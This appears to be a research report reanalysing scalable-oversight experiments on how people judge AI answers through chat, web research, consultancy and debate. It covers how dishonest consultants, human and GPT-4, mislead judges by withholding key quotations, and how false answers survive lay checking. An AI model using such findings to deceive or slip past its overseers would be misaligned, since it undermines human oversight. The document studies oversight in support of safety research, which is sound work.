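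Predictions from the free-reply accuracies are too high in all ten rows, by 12 points on average. People with an AI did considerably worse than selective deference would have allowed, apparently mainly because they often failed to get the right answer out of the model. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that people with GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a different question or left out something essential. The interface did not let people copy and paste the question, which probably made these mistakes more common.

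The people who first answered alone provide a better test, because we can compare their answers to the same question before and after the AI's help. With the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. Selective deference would produce very similar rates. Riedl and Weidmann put people's average accuracy when working alone at 55.5%, which implies that about 27% of their right answers were lucky guesses. If people deferred whenever they didn't know, and the model gave the right answer 54% of the time, they would correct 54% of their wrong answers and abandon 46% of their lucky guesses, or 12% of all their right answers (own calculation, treating all subjects and both models alike).

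In one of the pilot studies, Chang and colleagues found that in 63 of 66 cases where a person changed a wrong answer to the right one, the new answer was the one the model had given. People seldom worked out a correct answer that the model had not offered. They could still have verified some of the 63 answers before accepting them, but the published totals don't show how many. The public data could be used to investigate this by measuring how often people who were wrong at first accepted a different wrong answer from the model.

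Riedl and Weidmann interpret the same data as evidence that people did much more than defer to the AI. They fitted a statistical model of each person's ability and each question's difficulty, then selected the cases in which the person and the AI were each more likely than not to be wrong alone. In these cases, people working with the AI scored 4.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than whichever of the two did better alone. They consider this a conservative estimate of the gains from interaction.

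The comparison does not rule out selective deference, because someone who is probably wrong on a question can still sometimes know the answer. If the person and the AI are each right 40% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, selective deference on a four-option question scores 52%, 12 points better than either alone (own calculation).

Another of their results is harder to explain away. People whose skill at working with the AI was one standard deviation above average had an estimated score on these questions 7 points higher than if they had been right whenever either they or the AI would have been right alone (95% interval 0.2 to 13.5). Choosing well between two answers can't raise a score above that level, so the conversations must have produced some right answers that neither would have given alone. People needn't have checked the AI's answers for this to happen. Chang and colleagues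 examined questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself but that people got right with its help, and found that the model had given the right answer in nearly half of these conversations. People can apparently ask in ways that make the model more accurate, and then accept its answer. Bowman and colleagues noticed the same thing in 2022, when participants' simple prompting strategies seemed to lead their model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone.

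Eliciting better answers is a useful skill for anyone who works with AI, but in the oversight tree it raises *m* and leaves *v* unchanged. It would do little against a model that gives the same false answer no matter how the user phrases the question.

### Whether the tasks are still hard enough

In 2022, an overseer had plenty of room to improve on the model's MMLU score, but that room has mostly gone. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in 2026, which is above the estimate of about 90% for human experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes more generally that models now saturate, within months, tests designed to be challenging for years.

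With a model at 92.4% and the original participants' *k* of 0.43, selective deference would give a margin of about 3 points (own calculation). An experiment with 100 questions could not measure that margin reliably, let alone divide it into knowledge and verification. Mistakes in the answer key would also distort the measurement. An earlier review had found problems with between 1% and 8% of the questions in the five MMLU subjects that Chang and colleagues used. When fewer than 8% of a model's answers are marked wrong, some of those answers may be correct, and an overseer who wrongly overruled the model on them would be marked correct.

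The design has a similar problem with any test that current models have nearly mastered, because sandwiching requires a model that specialists can still correct. Harder questions would make the model err again and leave people with less knowledge to rely on. Recchia and colleagues limited that knowledge in their own experiments by using questions on which people working alone would do little better than guess.

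## Questions chosen so that overseers know almost nothing

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions chosen to leave selective deference little room to beat the AI. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. Each had two options, and the AI's recorded answers were right on 75% of them. In the first experiment, people working alone were right 55% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 10% of the answers, and selective deference would have made them right 77.5% of the time, only 2.5 points more than the AI (own calculation). To beat the AI by much more than that, they would have had to check its answers.

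In both experiments, people scored slightly below the AI. But they may have checked some answers, since an overseer can verify a fair number and still do worse than the AI.

### Four questions and a chat

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered one question from each subject. Each person got three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly, and one it had got wrong. They gave a probability for each option, talked with GPT-3.5, and then gave their final probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

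The instructions warned that the assistant was usually but not always right, and included tips from the earlier chat experiment, such as resetting the conversation to look for inconsistencies. They also banned outside sources. Before chatting, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

Final accuracy was 71%. The people who only chatted scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who also read the two arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. Some participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if another AI became more accurate by imitating their questioning, but this made no detectable difference.

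These figures are enough to estimate the oversight tree. There were 768 answers, 192 of them to questions that the model had got wrong. People were right on 72 of the 192, so *w* = 0.375. As 71% of 768 is about 545, they must have been right on about 473 of the other 576, so *h* is about 0.82. Then (own calculation):

*T* = 0.82 + 0.375 − 1 ≈ 0.20

*b* = (0.82 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.78

If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for *T* is about 0.12 to 0.27. With *k* = 0.10, the estimate for verification is 0.11, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.22. These estimates assume that people knew, verified and sided equally often whether the model was right or wrong.

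People knew or verified the answer on perhaps a fifth of the questions, but still scored four percentage points lower than the model because they overruled it too often. They rejected 72 wrong answers and about 103 right ones. Their rejections were better than random, since 41% of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers. But on a two-option question, rejecting the model's answer raises the expected score only if that answer is more likely wrong than right. If people had accepted the model's answer whenever they neither knew nor verified the answer themselves, they would have scored about 80% (own calculation).

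### Reading the 72 conversations

An estimate such as *T* = 0.20 depends on a formula, so it helps to compare it with what people did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's recorded answer was wrong, along with the participants' notes on their reasoning.

In 40 of them, the participants had got the model to contradict itself, which usually lowered their confidence in its answer, worked out the right answer by combining what they learned from several lines of questioning, or done both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 6, the participants learned nothing useful. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they intended, one broke the rules by using an outside source, and one said they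 already knew the answer.

Useful probing therefore preceded a right answer on 40 of the 192 questions (21%), almost the same as the estimate of *T*. However, *T* also includes knowledge, which the 40 conversations don't. The table divides the 72 right answers by how people reached them, first as the tree predicts and then as the hand-coding found (own calculation, with *k* = 0.10).

| How people came to be right | Tree | Hand-coding |
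|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 19 | 1 |
| Verified it, or probed usefully | 19 | 40 |
| Some other way | 34 | 31 |

The tree predicts far more knowledge and far less checking than the coders found. This may be partly because people with a correct hunch score above 50% when working alone but wouldn't claim to have known the answer. People may also have known fewer of the answers that the model got wrong, because the model made these errors itself rather than having them assigned at random. If people knew none of those answers, *v* rises from 0.11 to 0.17 (own calculation).

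The two methods also compare different things. With two options, *T* is the rate at which people reject wrong answers minus the rate at which they reject right ones, here 37.5% minus about 18%. If people had rejected wrong answers only as often as right ones, they would still have been right on about 34 of the 192 questions. The hand-coding doesn't adjust for this, because it covers only conversations in which people reached the right answer. GPT-3.5 probably also contradicted itself on some questions it had answered correctly, and some of the people who rejected a right answer may have probed just as carefully. Coding those 103 conversations would show how often probing misled people.

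Overseers can probe a model usefully without verifying its answer, since a contradiction may be evidence only about the model. When a question has only two options, they can reach the right answer just by losing faith in the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would be of little use against a model that is competently deceptive or consistently wrong.

The calculation of *w* treats the model as wrong in the 20 conversations where it argued for the right answer, so people who simply believed it are counted as having overruled it. If the model changed its answer equally often when its recorded answer was right, the errors in *h* and *w* cancel and *T* is unaffected. It probably changed more often when its recorded answer was wrong, since it was least reliable on those questions. If it never abandoned a right answer, leaving out the 20 conversations gives *w*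 = 52/172 and *T* of about 0.12, and subtracting knowledge then leaves almost nothing for verification (own calculation).

The close match between 0.20 and 21% is therefore partly luck. Hand-coding is more useful here for setting an upper limit on verification. Even if every participant verified the answer in the 40 conversations and in the 20 where the model argued for it, people verified no more than about 31% of the answers that the model had got wrong (own calculation, not counting the person who used an outside source).

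Recchia and colleagues have released code and data, so researchers should be able to replace the rounded totals above with exact counts. The most informative cases would be the roughly 90 in which a person's first answer and the model's recorded answer were both wrong.

### Arguments for both answers

Reading an argument for each option did not significantly affect overall accuracy. But in an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001).

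Each group gave about 96 answers to questions that the model had got wrong, and 72 of these answers were right across both groups. With those totals, the difference between the groups has to be at least about 23 percentage points to give this *p*-value, for example 26% against 49%. The table shows what follows from this, and how far people moved towards the model's recorded answer. I calculated every row except the first from the published totals, averages and regression coefficients.

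| | Chat only | Chat and both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | at most 26% | at least 49% |
| Truth-tracking, *T* | at most 0.09 | at least 0.30 |
| Siding, *b* | at least 0.82 | at most 0.73 |
| Movement towards the model's answer when it was right | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| Movement towards the model's answer when it was wrong | 1.16 | 0.44 |

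The movements are in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability a person gives to the model's answer. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 76% after a movement of 1.16 and at 61% after a movement of 0.44. Across both groups, the average movement was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong.

On these figures, people who only chatted could tell right answers from wrong ones no better than their little prior knowledge would allow. Those who read both arguments did considerably better, even though the two groups differed by only four points in overall accuracy. Most of their advantage was on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, and they lost some of it by trusting the model less when it was right.

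This is the most encouraging result in either experiment, but it should be read with some caution. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance. They had planned to test whether the arguments would widen the gap between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones. The gap was wider, at 0.84 instead of 0.59, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.48).

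The other group, who only chatted, had better Brier scores, a measure of calibration based on the error in stated probabilities. They were more confident in an AI that was usually right, so deferring to it improved their average score across all questions.

### Twenty minutes of research

Seven minutes of conversation with an unreliable model, and no other sources, gives people little chance to check anything. In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and far more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for basic pay of $17.50 per question.

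For each question, participants gave a first probability, read an answer with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They could not use other AI systems. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine. The AI's answer was fixed in advance, which avoids the problem of a model changing its answer during a conversation.

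GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions to look up as research guidance, each marked with its priority. For example, on a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it (*p* = 0.19). Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%.

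Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and these people averaged 73%. So a total of 74% is about what one would expect from people who never checked the AI, or from people who ignored it and did their own research. The participants who saw the AI's answers didn't ignore them, as their changes in confidence show.

The comparison with the ten people who had only the web is also worrying. Their score of 73% implies that they knew or found 46% of the answers. If people with both the web and GPT-4 did the same and took GPT-4's answer on the rest, they should get 86.5% right. Ten people are a rough baseline, but even the bottom of its 95% interval predicts 82% (own calculation, assuming the AI is equally accurate on the questions people can and can't research). The people who had both scored well below that.

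Seeing GPT-4's answer may have made people's research worse, perhaps because they looked for support for it instead of working on the question. Or GPT-4 may have been wrong on the questions that web research couldn't settle. In the extreme case, where people could settle only questions that GPT-4 had got right, deferring on the others would give them exactly 75%.

The spread of the scores fits the first explanation somewhat better. Two of the ten people who didn't see the AI's answers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who did. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. If seeing the answers made no difference, the chance that the top two scores would both come from the group of ten would be below 1% (own calculation). But the group was small, and Recchia and colleagues recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

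Among participants who saw the AI's answers but not the guidance, scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points. The standard deviation would have been about 6 if each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being right (own calculation). Participants must therefore largely have got the same questions right and wrong. That would happen if most of them followed the AI, but it could also happen if some questions were much harder than others.

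Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of the two best researchers' searches to try to pass on their skill. The trained model did no better when it simulated this kind of research than GPT-4o did when asked the questions directly.

### More confident in wrong answers

People moved towards GPT-4's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong. Without the guidance, they moved from their first to their final probability by an average of about 1.98 in log-odds when GPT-4 was right and 1.26 when it was wrong. Someone starting at 50% would end at 88% in the first case and 78% in the second (own calculation from the published averages and regression coefficients).

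Recchia and colleagues found that both groups moved further towards wrong answers after they began their own research. After researching a question about hearsay whose correct answer was Option B, one participant wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Research also raised the average probability that people gave to the right answer, but this is weak evidence that they were checking. GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, so the average would also have risen if people had become more confident in all of its answers for no good reason.

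People can reasonably trust an answer a little more after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing wrong should then raise confidence from 75% to 79%. But when research exposes a wrong answer, confidence should fall sharply. If it falls to 1%, the average change over all the wrong answers is a drop of almost 1 in log-odds (own calculation). More generally, people who weigh evidence accurately should on average lose confidence in false claims as they learn more. The participants gained confidence instead, so they gave their findings too much weight.

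Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the effect of misleading sources. All the wrong answers came from the same 12 questions, and the sources a layperson finds in 20 minutes may favour the wrong option on some of them. People who researched these questions without seeing an AI answer would then also have become confident in the wrong option. The ten people without AI answers could provide a first test of this. A better test would randomly show people either a right or a wrong AI answer to the same question, and see whether research moved both groups towards the right answer or each towards the answer it had seen.

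### Why the guidance didn't help

Experts in each subject rated the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They judged whether each suggested question was likely to lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction, and they did not see the priority GPT-4 had given it. On average, they approved 39% of all suggestions and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. They approved at least one suggestion in each of the 12 sets. They approved 10 of the 18 suggestions for surgery but only 4 of the 18 for Lojban (own tally).

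One participant described a sensible way to use the guidance: look up each suggested question and treat any conflict with the AI's answer as a warning. The participant found no conflict, but the AI's answer was wrong. When most of the suggestions turn up nothing useful, a false answer can pass every check a person has time for. The same model wrote the answers and the guidance, so both may also omit the same points.

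The guidance did affect confidence, but it seems to have made people more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right. People who received it moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right answers (about 1.75 compared with 1.98, own calculation).

A lack of effort doesn't explain the result very well. Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. Among the first 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without, at 72% against 74%. For the remaining 39, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for each right answer and told people that they could stop early or take longer. The guided group then scored 75%, while the group without guidance still scored 74% despite the large bonus. The researchers changed several things at once and the second wave was small, so it is hard to say whether the bonus helped the guided group.

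### Lay judges, two options and simple help

Recchia and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about scalable oversight in general from their results. They tested a single round of opposing arguments and a list of research questions, both simpler forms of help than a debate over several turns. They also know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model that has shown any oversight method to be better than open consultancy.

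The judges were laypeople. An expert would know more of the answers and would probably be better at checking the rest. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know how a case should be decided still knows which rules to look up. The experiments can't show how much of the confirmation bias would remain with expert judges.

Limiting questions to two options makes oversight look easier in one respect, because an overseer who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. On a four-option question, an overseer who rejected a wrong answer and guessed among the rest would be right only a third of the time. If much of the useful probing in the first experiment consisted of catching the model in contradictions, it would have led to fewer right answers on questions with more options.

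## Judging claims about a story the judge has not read

Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew about a tenth of the answers, with an AI that was right three quarters of the time. In an earlier experiment, Michael and colleagues asked judges about fictional stories they had not read, so the judges had almost no relevant knowledge, even less than Recchia's participants. In consultancy, the expert argued for the right answer only half of the time, so always agreeing with the expert was no more accurate than a coin toss.

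### Hidden stories and certified quotations

The questions came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used. Michael and colleagues chose science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. Judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

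The judge began each session by giving a probability for each answer. The experts, who could read the whole story, then argued in writing. In debate, each expert could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a lone consultant got double. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge could be sure that they matched the story word for word, but not that they were complete or in context. Experts could also type out passages as ordinary text, without this guarantee. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then continue or stop.

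Judges earned an hourly wage and competed for the best average score. The score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on the right answer scores −1, while one who ends with only 1% on it scores below −6.

Nineteen people served as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. In some sessions GPT-4 played the experts, but the judges were always people.

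In 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%, and in 97% it was between 35% and 65%. If these probabilities were accurate, *k* was at most about 0.14, which assumes that every starting probability was at the extreme end of its range (own calculation). The true value is probably much closer to zero. Judges' hunches may even have made them less accurate, because the researchers had picked questions that hasty readers tended to get wrong. Almost all of the judges' truth-tracking must therefore come from something they learned during the session.

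### Why agreeing cannot raise the score

When the consultant is right in exactly half of the sessions, the siding rate *b* drops out of the oversight tree's formula for overall accuracy, which becomes:

*A* = (1 + *T*)/2

A judge who sides with the consultant more often gets more sessions right when the consultant is honest and equally many more wrong when the consultant is dishonest, so overall accuracy stays the same. Accuracy of 74% therefore requires a *T* of 0.48 in consultancy, whereas in Recchia and colleagues' research experiment it was compatible with no checking at all.

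The same formula works for debate, where there is no single expert to defer to. A judge who learns nothing might always pick the first debater, or the one arguing for the shorter answer. Any such habit gives 50% accuracy if it is unrelated to which side is right. The table gives the results for all 413 sessions (*T* and its intervals are this report's calculations, assuming independent sessions).

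| Setting | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | *T* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.48 | 0.30–0.65 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.39–0.74 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.61 | 0.43–0.78 |

Judges clearly learned something in every setting. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. With human experts, the difference in accuracy was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and the difference in *T* was 0.21, with an interval from about zero to 0.42 (own calculation). With GPT-4 as the expert, there was no detectable difference.

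Michael and colleagues also suggest that more skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse, since human experts did better than GPT-4 in debate and deceived judges more in consultancy. Neither difference is statistically significant, and nor is their combined effect. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 0.25 larger in *T* with human experts than with GPT-4, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.58 (own calculation). If the trend held, it would be a strong argument for debate, because future AI systems will probably argue better than GPT-4 did.

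### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right 60% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy was 74%, so if the sessions split evenly, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. For GPT-4, the published accuracies are 74% with an honest consultant and 87% with a dishonest one. These percentages are enough to estimate *T* and *b* (own calculation, assuming an even split and the same *T* with honest and dishonest consultants).

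| | Human consultant | GPT-4 consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, honest consultant | 88% | 74% |
| Judge right, dishonest consultant | 60% | 87% |
| Truth-tracking, *T* | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Siding, *b* | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval for *b* | 0.55–0.91 | 0.12–0.62 |

The standard error of each *T* is about 0.09. An uneven split between honest and dishonest consultants would have a smaller effect. If 45% or 55% of the human consultants had been honest, *T* would be about 0.51 or 0.45, respectively (own calculation). Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the sessions as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so anyone can replace these reconstructed figures with exact counts.

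The siding rate was 0.76, but in this setting *b* probably measures how persuasive one-sided evidence is more than it measures deference. Judges had no good reason to defer to an expert who lied half of the time. However, they heard only one side, and an expert who can choose from the whole story can usually find passages that seem to support either answer. A judge who finds those passages convincing sides with the expert without trusting them.

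For GPT-4 the siding rate is below one half, meaning that judges who hadn't worked out the answer tended to pick the option GPT-4 was arguing against. That would amount to distrust, but the interval includes 0.5, so the judges may have been guessing. The difference between the two siding rates is less likely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.02, own calculation).

In one session, GPT-4 correctly argued that a story never reveals why a murderer is after the main character. The judge found it suspicious that GPT-4 offered evidence only on request, and gave the other answer a 99% probability. In the project's feedback sessions, where participants compared tactics, one tip was to treat arguments with very few quotations as a sign of dishonesty. This rule is risky when judging GPT-4, which quoted less than half as much per round as human consultants did.

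Distrust did not lower the judges' overall accuracy, because *b* has no effect on accuracy when the consultant is right half of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a judge with the same *T* of 0.61 would score about 75% at a siding rate of 0.33 and 88% at 0.76 (own calculation). Consultancy is a good way to measure *T*, but it would be a mistake to apply its siding rates to an assistant that is usually right.

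Another explanation for the GPT-4 figures involves no distrust. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can easily catch a badly told lie but may still doubt an honest AI however long they question it. If judges recognised 74% of GPT-4's wrong answers, confirmed 47% of its right ones and guessed on the rest, with *b* = 0.5, they would produce exactly the accuracies in the table (own calculation).

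The same ambiguity is more worrying in the results for human consultants. If *T* can differ between honest and dishonest sessions, judges could have seen through anywhere from none to 55% of the human consultants' false cases (own calculation). If they saw through none, every right verdict against a dishonest consultant would have come from general doubt about consultants.

The rule that siding can't raise accuracy has an exception when judges expose dishonest consultants and confirm honest ones at different rates. A judge who exposes 60% of dishonest consultants but can never confirm an honest one would score 80% by believing every consultant they haven't exposed, compared with 65% by tossing a coin for those consultants (own calculation). Believing a consultant who has survived questioning is sensible when the questioning would usually have exposed a liar. Michael and colleagues' total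 of 74% therefore shows that judges learned something from questioning consultants, but not whether they learned it by confirming truths or by catching lies.

### Hiding a sentence from the judge

The researchers published several sessions about the same question to show how the settings differ. The judge has to say why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in one of the stories, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

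In the human debate, the honest debater opened by quoting a passage in which the arrested Cubans complain that they were "framed by a fat little Russian". The judge asked for proof that the Russian was Pashkov. The debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, and later a line in which he plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge assigned a 99% probability to the right answer.

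In the human consultancy, a dishonest consultant kept returning to Pashkov's remark, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked sensible questions, including what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant mentioned the arrest but left out the complaint about being framed. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After eleven replies from the consultant, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability, while noting that "evidence could be being hidden here".

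This judge tried hard to check the answer and suspected what was going wrong, but had no way to find a sentence they didn't know existed. In the debate, a debater who had the whole story and a reason to find that sentence showed it to the judge immediately.

Consultancy judges sometimes uncovered hidden text. In another story, people become "changelings", humans altered for life on other planets. A dishonest consultant claimed that they did so mainly to gain superhuman powers. The software numbered the position of each highlighted quotation, so the judge could see where the consultant had skipped text and asked for it. One of the missing fragments was "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". Over two replies, the judge's probability for the consultant's answer fell from 65% to 10%. This is full verification, because the judge used the story itself to reject the expert's claim. The researchers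 selected this session as an example and describe its outcome as atypical of consultancies.

### What truth-tracking includes in a debate

*T* includes, by definition, every way a judge can be right that doesn't depend on which answer the expert defends. In a debate, this can include much besides checking. The researchers published five randomly chosen human debates, and judges were right in four of them, for quite different reasons.

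One question was why a woman could claim an asteroid as her own. The honest debater quoted her explanation that small asteroids belong by common law to whoever is on them. The judge asked the opponent for evidence that she was lying and got none. The judge decided for the honest debater, mainly because of the quotation and otherwise because the opponent had not answered it.

In a debate about two characters' feelings, the judge stopped after one round and assigned 99% probability to the right answer, relying mostly on the intuition that a prisoner would hardly be excited to be in a cell. In another debate, the judge had already assigned 75% to the right answer when the dishonest debater used a whole turn to ask, "have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge complained about the emojis and voted for the honest debater. The dishonest debater had in effect given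 up, so the verdict is little evidence of how the judge would have done against a determined liar.

One judge chose the wrong answer after catching a debater in a false statement for the second time. The judge felt comfortable deciding against the debater "for that fact alone", but the debater was defending the right answer and had misread the story. A false statement is evidence that a debater is unreliable, but it supports the opposing answer only to the extent that unreliable debaters tend to defend wrong answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate (2018) would have had judges automatically vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters also make mistakes.

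A judge can also learn from what a debater leaves unanswered. If a claim would be easy to refute and the opponent doesn't refute it, the claim is probably true. This may explain why human debaters persuaded judges with fewer quotations than human consultants used. The judge can make this inference without understanding the evidence, but it depends on the opponent being competent and trying to win. It therefore belongs in *T* as long as both debaters are good, but would become unreliable if the honest debater were much weaker.

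Participants advised each other to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, because it often revealed the right answer when it argued for a wrong one, even without an opponent. This skill at handling a particular model could account for much of the *T* of 0.61 in AI consultancy, and it might be useless against a model with more practice at deception. Judges also differed especially widely in this setting. According to the researchers' statistical model, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97% of the time, and one equally far below about 53% (own calculation from the published estimates).

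*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later project that ran into the same weakness. The researchers asked people with no programming experience to judge AI arguments about code. They abandoned this design mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

### What the mistakes suggest about checking

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong. The table shows counts for the most relevant labels, reconstructed for this report from the published percentages. A session can have several labels.

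| What went wrong | Consultancy (25 wrong) | Debate (24 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 | – |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 5 | 9 |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 6 | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 2 | 3 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 2 | 2 |
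| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 5 | 11 |

If the sessions split evenly, dishonest consultants won 19 of them. In about two thirds of these, 13 sessions, the judge never obtained the evidence that would have settled the question (own calculation). These judges tried to check, failed, and then sided with the consultant, more because they lacked access to the story than because they were lazy or trusting. If they had seen the missing evidence and decided correctly in all 13 sessions, consultancy accuracy would have been 87.5%, slightly above the 84% in debate (own calculation). That is probably too optimistic, because some of these judges also made other mistakes. Even so, the missing evidence could account for the whole advantage of debate.

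In debate, the evidence more often reached the judge, who then overlooked it or stopped too soon. A third of the wrong verdicts in debate came after only one round or immediately after the judge had changed their mind. Requiring another round would be an easy remedy, though it would also lengthen the debates that judges rightly ended early.

These labels cover only wrong verdicts, so they don't directly show how judges reached the 130 right ones. They do allow a rough estimate of how much style contributed. At most five wrong verdicts in debate involved superficial behaviour or rhetoric. If such cues were unrelated to the truth, they would also have produced about five right verdicts and added nothing to *T*. If they pointed to the honest debater 80% of the time, five wrong verdicts would imply about twenty right ones, and style would account for roughly 0.10 of the *T* of 0.69 (own calculation).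 Style could explain most of *T* only if it almost always pointed to the honest debater. This seems unlikely among trained debaters who regularly argued both sides, although a few of the dishonest ones clearly weren't trying.

Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%, so judges can't have succeeded by reading most of it. Debate judges did better than consultancy judges with about 60% as much quoted text. Part of this difference in text may come from consultancy judges continuing longer when a case was hard, which also makes the length of chat conversations difficult to interpret. But the result fits the Pashkov sessions, in which a few well-chosen lines were more useful than pages of quotations from one side.

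Much of the truth-tracking in human debate seems to have come from judges weighing quotations against claims. To calculate an exact share, someone would have to label the right verdicts too. The tree also classifies each verdict as either tracked or not, but judges often ended only 60% or 65% confident in an answer. A signal detection analysis of the same results would treat their evidence as a matter of degree.

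### Practice, stopping and the kind of question

The researchers did not assign sessions to the four settings entirely at random. They collected data from February to August 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over the summer. When they allowed for differences between judges, the advantage of human debate over human consultancy barely remained significant (*p* = 0.0487). This adjustment can't remove the effect of practice. Participants had plenty of experience with human debates before they started on consultancies, so some of the gap may come from judges still learning how to question a consultant.

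Judges also saw the right answer after each session, and the experts came from the same small group. Over several months, a judge could learn how these people wrote when defending a false answer. Any such skill would raise *T* but wouldn't help much against an unfamiliar expert.

Judges decided when to stop, so *T* depends partly on how much patience the rules encouraged. These judges lost 0.05 points for each additional round and had other things to do. Judges with stronger incentives might have found more. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The others were right in about 80%, which gives a *T* of 0.59 (own calculation). Picking out the best two afterwards exaggerates the difference, but their results suggest that people can do better than the average here. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, with AI judges,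 debate beat the alternatives once the judge was above a certain level of capability.

Judges were also overconfident, which the accuracy figures don't show. In human debates, the average judge scored −0.89. In the other three settings the averages were between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and leaving. They were right at least three quarters of the time, but they lost many points when they were confident and wrong, and each extra round lowered their score further. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

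Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, which corresponds to a *T* of 0.85. If the shortfall comes from questions that even a perfect judge would get right only half the time, *T* on the other questions was about 0.81 in human debate and 0.56 in human consultancy (own calculation).

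The type of question probably matters most for oversight. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a sentence quoted from it, so the experts knew more than the judge but didn't have to reason better. A quotation from a proof or a medical trial may mean little to a layperson, even if an expert selects it honestly. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) sees the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but cautions that it covers only one domain.

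The judges also had no stake in the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* later found that people who already held views about COVID-19 were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but because of those views, *k* was no longer close to zero.

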